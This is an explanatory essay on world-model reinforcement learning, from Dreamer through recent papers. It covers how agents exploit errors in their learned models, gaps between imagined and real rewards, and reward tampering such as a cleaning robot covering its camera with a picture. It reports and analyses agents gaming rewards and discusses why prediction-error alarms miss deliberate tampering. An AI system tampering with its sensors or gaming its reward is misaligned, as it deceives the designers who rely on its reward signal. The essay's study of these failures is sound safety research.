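Dreamer is a family of agents that learn their behaviour inside a world model. The third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, learned over 150 tasks with the same settings and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
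2. An encoder compresses each observation $x_t$ into a short code $z_t$. Another network keeps a running memory, $h_t$, of earlier codes and actions. Together they form the latent state, $s_t=(h_t,z_t)$.
3. The world model learns from the stored experience to predict the next code from memory. It also learns to work out from each latent state what the agent observed, what reward it received and whether the episode continued.
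4. Starting from a stored moment, the model imagines a sequence of 16 latent states while the policy chooses the actions. The reward predictor gives each imagined state a reward.
5. A critic estimates the rewards beyond the 16 steps, and training makes actions with high imagined returns more likely.

The part of the training objective that covers step 3's observations, rewards and continuation signals is

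$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid s_t)$$

where $c_t$ records whether the episode continued. The reward $r_t$ is the one the agent actually received. Dreamer's reward predictor therefore reads an inferred state, as Hibbard's utility function does, but training fits it to observation-defined rewards. If a picture ever covered the lens and brought a reward, the predictor could learn to value that latent state, and the policy could then practise putting up the picture in imagination.

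A latent state can also leave out what the designer cares about. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* compares two ways of training an encoder on a simulated jet engine whose true condition the experimenters know. The engine slowly wears out, and a layer of dust and deposits hides the wear until the agent cleans it off. An encoder trained through reward tracked the deposits, which the policy had to react to, but discarded information about the wear. An encoder trained to predict the observations recovered the wear better but did not track the deposits. A designer who wanted to reward low wear could not have read the wear from the reward-trained encoder.

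### How planning finds a model's errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose the cleaning robot compares plans that are all worth 0.5, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1. The best-looking of 10 plans will seem to be worth 0.65 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 will seem to be worth 0.82. The robot gets 0.5 whichever plan it chooses, so searching more plans makes it more overconfident even though its model is no worse.

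Errors also build up when a model makes predictions from its own predictions. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that changes the rules of a simple simulated world, the error of a Dreamer-style model grew about fourfold by the sixteenth step. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates errors in predicting what will happen from errors in predicting the reward. For example, a robot might wrongly predict that sweeping dirt behind a door will make the dirt vanish, or it might correctly predict that the dirt will stay there but wrongly expect a reward for a clean floor.

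*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its expected return according to the model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

An exploitable model ranks a worse policy above a better one. The definition is adapted from that of a hackable reward function, with a wrong model in place of a wrong reward. The paper proves that, if policies may change over time in any way, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of policies matches the true ranking or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equal.

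This theorem guarantees only that a misranked pair of policies exists. The two might differ very little in value, and training might never find them. The paper also uses a relaxed version of the definition to derive a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation.

### A shooting game in a dream

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a game in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model on them to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model and tested it in the real game.

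In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the learned model from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These tricks worked only in the model, and they were easier to find because the controller could read the model's hidden memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the model harder to exploit by adding randomness. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the model samples from the futures it considers possible. They trained controllers at five temperatures and got these average scores:

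| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averaged 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the model was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

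The gap at a temperature of 0.10 is weak evidence of exploitation, because at that setting the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence, because the controller triggered that error by moving.

### Imagined and real results in recent agents

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested a policy in a much larger game, where two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. The policy trained only in imagined games, each 1,400 steps long. Kieto used real games to measure its progress and, later, to retrain the model.

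At first, extra training ruined the policy, which rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to 8 or fewer within four to six updates. No measure from the imagined games tracked the collapse, and imagined reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Kills and deaths in the real games fell along with wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the designer's penalty for dying also discouraged fighting. Removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, so the model's errors were only part of the cause.

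Kieto then retrained the model continuously on the policy's newest games and penalised the policy for straying far from the version that had done best in real games. These changes, along with removing the penalty for dying, raised the share of real games won from 34 to 70 per cent. Both figures are for games played from the side of the map that has a large advantage. The opponent, a policy supplied with the game, won every game from that side when it played itself, and no policy won from the other side.

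The original model was well calibrated on its training games, but in games played by the policy it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as there were. After retraining, its prediction was within 16 per cent of the actual number. Using the retrained model, without changing the policy's training method, raised the win rate by 9 percentage points.

The gap between imagined and real rewards can be especially large when rewards are rare. Khassanov (2026) reports in *When the World Model Lies* that a Dreamer agent in a maze had an average imagined reward of 1.50, compared with 0.03 in its stored experience. The gap disappeared when rewards were frequent. This comparison is weaker than Kieto's because stored experience includes the behaviour of older policies, but the agent's return in separate tests also stayed below 0.05.

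Agents don't always exploit errors in their world models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when an agent swung a jointed pendulum upright. The paper attributes this to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step, which lets the agent correct course before errors build up.

### Robots trained in imagined video

Trial and error on physical robots is slow, so some researchers train robot policies inside a video model, which generates the images that should follow each movement. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In one example, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the real gripper fails. Rewarding the policy for such videos teaches it to produce imagined successes.

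In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a robot policy's success rate in generated video could keep rising while its rate in the actual test environment, a conventional simulator, lagged behind. The two rates became more consistent after the researchers retrained the video model on attempts by the updated policy. Adding 1,000 of these attempts to 1,500 older ones gave an average success rate of 82.5 per cent on two groups of tasks, compared with 77.5 per cent when the added attempts came from the old policy. Starting generated attempts near the point where the robot usually failed also helped, because fewer errors built up beforehand.

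An agent can learn useful skills even from an imperfect video model. On a physical robot arm, the method raised the average success rate across three tasks from 51 to 80 per cent.

Video models may predict too much success because their training data consists mainly of successful demonstrations. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two models overestimated the success of weaker policies the most, which made weak and strong policies look more alike. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found substantial gaps in their ability to reproduce the ways robot policies fail.

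Making a model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes an experiment that labelled every replay with altered actions as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This made the model less optimistic, but on new examples its values for successful and failing actions differed by only 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the paper's own method. That method had no statistically established benefit when the robot used it to choose the best of several actions.

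*WMPO* (2025) reports more reassuring results. Its video model failed to show a square block getting stuck on a stick, but such errors were relatively rare in validation tests. Kieto's results suggest that errors may become more common as a policy moves away from the behaviour in the training data.

### Plans that pass through impossible states

Some planners imagine intermediate targets and try to reach them one at a time. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studied such planners in a game where the agent must collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. Some imagined targets could never occur, such as a scene without the agent in it. Others were situations that can occur in the game but that the agent could no longer reach. For instance, the agent can't drop the sword or the shield, but one agent that already had both planned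 a route through a situation in which it had neither.

About 3 per cent of the targets one planner generated could never occur, and 5 per cent were out of reach from the agent's current situation. Such targets can look attractive because the agent never reaches them, so it never learns that its estimate of their value was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from state $s$ to target $g$:

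$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The estimate is 0 when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. If the agent can never reach the target, repeated updates push the estimate towards infinity, so the agent can reject it. The evaluator has to train on imagined targets as well as places the agent has visited, because otherwise its training data contains too few impossible targets.

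Agents with the evaluator made fewer plans involving impossible targets and did better on new tasks. Both test environments were small enough for the experimenters to calculate which targets were reachable. The evaluator would not stop a robot from covering its lens, because a covered lens is a reachable state.

### Prediction error as an alarm

A world model might help an agent notice false observations, because they should be harder to predict. Hong (2026) tested this idea in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* using four simulated walking and running robots. After 300 normal steps, Hong gradually altered the robots' velocity readings and checked whether the model's prediction errors rose above their usual level.

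When the readings drifted steadily in one direction, the detectors missed nearly all of the drift below a certain rate and soon caught nearly all of it above that rate. Larger models predicted more accurately but hardly changed this threshold, because the main detector compared each error with the normal variation in errors, which also shrank. A one-legged hopping robot often fell before any detector could respond. At one drift rate it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector raised an alarm.

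None of the detectors detected drift that moved the readings up and down in a regular wave. Hong concludes that prediction errors contain no information about this kind of drift, but the wave may be hard to detect partly because it is so much smaller than the steady drift it is compared with. At an intensity of 0.01, steady drift shifts the readings by 7 after 700 steps, while the wave never shifts them by more than 0.01.

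Prediction error is even less useful for detecting deliberate tampering. When a robot puts a picture in front of its own lens, its model predicts that it will see the picture. A still picture is easier to predict than a busy office, so the prediction error could fall. To detect the tampering, an alarm would have to check what the model predicts about the lens and the floor, which again requires finding where the model represents them.

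### Capable agents have world models anyway

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one in. Designers therefore could not solve the problem of tampering in such agents just by adding a world model.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose you want to know how often one pass of the robot's brush removes a stain. You could offer the robot a choice between two goals for its next 100 attempts, removing the stain at most 60 times or more than 60 times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If you repeat the question with other numbers, you can estimate how often the brush works from where the robot's choice switches.

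The theorem describes an agent by two numbers. Its goals can have up to $n$ steps, and it achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If an action really leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so $\delta=0.5$. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when $n$ is 101 and at most 0.01 when $n$ is 10,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, even from an agent that often fails.

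The theorem has exceptions. If an agent's goals depend only on the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. An agent can also be competent without knowing much about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound for $n=101$ is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. So a robot could be good at many tasks but know almost nothing about an unusual way to tamper.

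Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. A robot with only a camera doesn't, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it knows what is behind a picture. The theorem also applies only to agents that can achieve many different goals, whereas a robot with a single routine may learn only how that routine and its surroundings interact. But the theorem undermines the idea that a world model is itself a safeguard, because the agents most able to carry out a long tampering plan are also most likely to have a good model.

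### A wrong model or a wrong goal

Let $\hat J$ be the return the agent imagines for a plan, $J_{\text{obs}}$ the return it would really receive, and $J^*$ the return it would receive if rewards measured what the designer wanted. The total overestimate then has two parts:

$$\hat J-J^*=(\hat J-J_{\text{obs}})+(J_{\text{obs}}-J^*)$$

An agent can misjudge a plan because of error in its model, including its reward predictor, or because of error in the reward itself. A more accurate model reduces the model error for each plan but leaves the reward error unchanged.

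Suppose the cleaning robot has 100 steps and considers three plans. It can clean normally, run its brush at top speed, or hold up a picture. Its first model wrongly predicts that the fast brush makes dust disappear, when really the dust settles again. The model also knows too little about pictures to predict that one would fool the scoring program. The robot then learns about the brush from its own attempts, and later learns about pictures when one happens to fall in front of the lens:

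| Plan | First prediction | After learning about the brush | After learning about pictures | Reward really received | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean normally | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Run the brush at top speed | 95 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hold up a picture | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The robot first chooses the fast brush. The first lesson makes its model more accurate, and it switches to normal cleaning, which raises the true value of its behaviour from 40 to 80. The second lesson also makes the model more accurate, but the robot then switches to the picture, which lowers the true value to 0.

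Retraining on a policy's own experience, as Kieto did and as Jiang and colleagues did, corrects errors like the one about the brush. Their experiments provide little evidence about the picture. In Kieto's game, the policy could not reach the program that recorded wins. In Jiang and colleagues' work, a network gave each generated image a reward of 1 if it rated success at least 50 per cent likely. A perfect video model would remove false grasps from those images. But if a real picture could fool the network, the model would correctly show the picture and the policy would still earn the reward.

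A better world model can deter an agent from tampering whose risks a weaker model would underestimate, and a goal like Hibbard's depends on a good model. But if the agent's goal is still the observed reward, a better model makes successful tampering easier to plan.
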